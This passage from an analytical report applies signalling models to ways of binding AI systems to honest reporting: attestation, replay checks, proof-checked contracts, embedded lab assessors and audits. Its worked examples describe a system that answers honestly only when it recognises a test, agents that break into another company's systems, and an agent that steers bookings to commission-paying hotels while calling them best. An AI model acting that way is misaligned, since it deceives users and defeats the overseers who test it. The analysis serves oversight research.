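| The same, but the operator can secretly replace half of the reports | Partial commitment | 0 | 0.7 |
| A monitor catches 80 percent of false "guilty" reports | Partial auditing | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| The truth comes out after each case, and a patient sender keeps its name | Reputation | 0.3 | 1 |
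| Every report comes with proof, and readers know that the proof exists | Verifiable disclosure | 0.3 | 1 |

Knowing the reporting rule helps the adviser's receiver but not the judge. Users therefore gain more from testing a system's reporting rule when its aims are close to theirs, and more from checking individual claims when its aims are further from theirs.

The same system can also be in different rows for different readers. A hospital that compares thousands of an AI system's diagnoses with later outcomes can estimate its rule, at least until the next update. A patient who reads one diagnosis and never sees the hospital's figures is in the first row.

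## What could bind an AI system to a reporting rule?

An AI system's weights already fix a reporting rule, but users don't know the rule and can't tell whether the operator has changed it. Engineers, auditors and lawmakers are working on both problems. Some of their methods show which program produced a report, some limit what the system can do, and others let outsiders study how the developer trains and monitors the system.

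### Showing which program ran

An operator can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that signs a statement of the code it is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that outsiders can check the signature and confirm that a particular model produced a particular output. A zero-knowledge proof would establish the same thing mathematically without revealing the weights or the input.

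Neither attested inference nor zero-knowledge proofs are available to ordinary users yet. Ansari surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and found that none offered attested inference through its model interface, although Google sells the underlying technology to cloud customers. Ansari estimates that attested inference is two to three years away and zero-knowledge proofs five to ten, and judges none of the surveyed devices adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

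A verifier can also rerun the declared model on recorded inputs and flag outputs that differ too much. Let ε be the chance that such a check exposes a dishonest operator in any one case. The operator passes n checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and if this is at least α, then

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) uses this bound to turn replay into a probabilistic guarantee. With α = 0.05 and 100 clean checks, ε is at most 3 percent. An operator who swaps models in 1 percent of cases would still have a 37 percent chance of passing all 100 checks. Replay also works less well for some models than for others, because models differ in how consistently they give the same answer to the same input. Zhou found a 5.8-fold variation in this determinism across nine models.

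Both methods certify the program but not its honesty, so a program that calls every defendant guilty would pass. In the override model, attestation moves x, the probability that the announced rule produces the message, towards 1. This helps only if somebody has also measured the rule. Attestation then provides assurance that the tested program is still the one in use, which a certified test sample needs.

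The certificate must also cover more than the weights. Zhou describes an agent that is certified for writing and testing code and later gains a web browser. Its program is the same, so a check on the program alone misses the change. Zhou proposes putting a digital fingerprint of the complete tool list in the certificate, so that adding any tool invalidates the certificate. But the agent's memories and stored preferences can change without invalidating it, so an instruction placed there could still alter the agent's reports.

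### Blocking actions that break a contract

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) restricts what an agent can do without constraining its program. The parties write their agreement in a formal language. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through tools that the contract lists. Each time it uses a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

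The Airlock also decides what the agent has to prove. For each tool, a model lists every state of the world that an action might lead to. In every state consistent with what the agent can see, the agent must show that

- the model lists at least one resulting state, and
- every state it lists satisfies the contract.

Without the first condition, an action outside the model's scope would pass automatically, because there would be no listed state to break the contract.

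In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may spend at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof that the booking follows the rules. The agent requests a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books a hotel rated 8 for €900. If it next tried to spend €1,200, that would also fail, because the total would be €2,100. The agency collects its €300 fee only when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has come through.

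The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, because the Airlock never relies on the agent's reasoning. The guarantee does depend on the proof checker, the Airlock's own software and the models of the tools. If a tool's model leaves out something that can happen, the Airlock may approve an action that breaks the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues also concede that enforcement cannot fix a contract whose terms are wrong.

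Some clauses require a judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties agree on an "expert", which can be a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. If the expert is an AI, the family depends on the reports of a second AI system. The parties know its prompt and can keep it fixed, but would have to test the system to learn how often it gives a bad hotel a 7.

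The closest formal case is delegation, in which the receiver fixes a menu and the sender picks from it. Among the hotels rated 7 or more, the agent can still choose the one that pays the highest commission, just as the adviser takes his favourite action below the cap. It can also tell the family that this hotel was the best, since the contract restricts bookings, payments and the passport but not opinions. Only claims the agent has to prove, such as that the trip is complete, work like verifiable disclosure.

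### Assessors inside the laboratories

A formal contract cannot show whether training has given a model a habit of misleading people. To study this, outsiders need to see how the developer works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee.

Two trials took place in 2026. In March, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to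 leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The heads of both companies promised employee-like access in September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive it and would publish its results. Anthropic uses outsiders to review the evidence and vouch for the conclusions because making some of the evidence public would help malicious actors or competitors.

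OpenAI's first phase, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). Transluce's project comes closest to checking a reporting rule, but it examines the tests and does not certify the model's reports.

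OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

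These terms make the developer a sender who has proof and chooses how much of it to show. A developer that refuses may be hiding bad news or merely protecting a trade secret, so readers cannot assume the worst, just as they could not when some senders were silent because they had no proof. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, help a little. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers then at least know that evidence is missing.

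Embedded assessors also resemble the inspector who told the judge which rule the prosecutor had chosen. The inspector's reports became useless once he was wrong too often, and nobody has measured how often embedded assessors are wrong.

### Audits and penalties

Penalties can deter false reports even when audits are rare, but only if the sender cares about them. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a legal person liable for a breach, and that legal duties alone would not give it a reason to comply. Fines therefore work through the developer, which can respond only to the extent that it can detect and correct its system's false reports.

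Charnock and colleagues quote two existing requirements. Under Illinois' SB 315, large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section that requires the framework. An auditor could find a developer compliant without testing whether its models report truthfully. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

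The embedded assessments are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI link theirs to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. There is also no settled standard for how independent evaluators must be. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

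Lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent than audits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The case concerns what OpenAI's agents did, and it would affect what they report only if courts also penalised false reports.

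### Tests that the system can recognise

Even if a test accurately measures a system's reporting rule, the system may behave differently in use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight. Attestation does not help, because a single fixed program can report honestly when its input looks like a test and dishonestly otherwise.

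Suppose a system with the prosecutor's preferences reports truthfully when it thinks it is being tested and otherwise calls every defendant guilty. It recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real cases for tests. In testing, it calls only 10 percent of innocent defendants guilty, far below the 3/7 that the judge can tolerate, so she trusts it. In use, it calls 90 percent of innocent defendants guilty. She convicts 93 percent of all defendants and reaches the just verdict in 37 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent if she ignored the system.

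If a system recognises a share h of tests and mistakes a share f of real cases for tests, its rate of false reports in use can exceed the rate in tests by at most h − f, which is 0.8 in this example. Even if the tests found no false reports, the judge could safely rely on the system's reports only if h − f were at most 3/7. Testers can therefore make their results more informative by making tests harder to tell from real cases, or by studying records of real use, as Apollo plans to do inside OpenAI. But records of real use can also mislead if the system knows someone is monitoring it.

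Test scores can also diverge from users' experience even when no system recognises that it is being tested. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which developers invest in whatever raises their scores. Keeping the test questions private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few.

### Reputation when the sender can be replaced

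Reputation is a poor substitute for commitment in AI systems, because users often never learn whether a report was right and developers replace models within months.

Suppose an AI system with the prosecutor's preferences could be withdrawn at any time, with the same chance every day, and that the truth about each case comes out after a delay D. Judges believe the system until the first lie comes to light and ignore it from then on. If it calls everyone guilty, it wins every case until then. If it is honest, it wins 30 percent of cases for as long as it stays in service. With an average service life of T, honesty pays only if

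1 − e^(−D/T) ≤ 0.3,

which means that T must be at least 2.8 times D. If errors in a report take a year to surface, the system would have to stay in service for almost three years on average.

The number of copies doesn't affect this result, because adding copies increases the gains from lying and from honesty in the same proportion. Copies make it easier to build a record, because they share weights and a lie by one is therefore evidence about all of them, provided somebody collects the cases. But a copy whose conversation is about to end has no future credibility of its own to protect, so the record would deter it from lying only if it cared about the credibility of the other copies. Training may or may not produce that concern.

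The developer keeps its name when one model replaces another, so the developer, rather than the model, may be able to build the reputation. Users can then judge a new model by an earlier model's record only if the developer's methods carry over.

### Who gains from a binding device

Even if these devices worked perfectly, users would not necessarily be better off. The table compares a system with the prosecutor's preferences to one with the adviser's bias of 0.12.

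| What binds the system | Prosecutor: convictions | Prosecutor: just verdicts | Adviser: receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.7 | 0.0352 |
| The rule that suits the sender best, which users know | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A truthful rule | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| A rule that exaggerates, which users believe is truthful | 1 | 0.3 | 0.0144 |

In the second row, the prosecutor receives the whole gain from being bound. A developer whose interests conflict with its users' could therefore want attestation more than they do, since attestation would make a carefully slanted rule believable. Users gain when they can insist on a truthful rule before relying on the system. A hospital or government department may have the bargaining power to do this, but a single patient does not.

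The last row shows what happens if users take a certificate of which program ran as proof that the program is honest. The exaggerating prosecutor gets everyone convicted, and the judge would do much better to ignore the prosecutor. The adviser's receiver loses 0.0144 because she takes inflated reports at face value, but this is less than half her loss under cheap talk. Misplaced trust therefore does far less damage when the system's aims are close to the user's.
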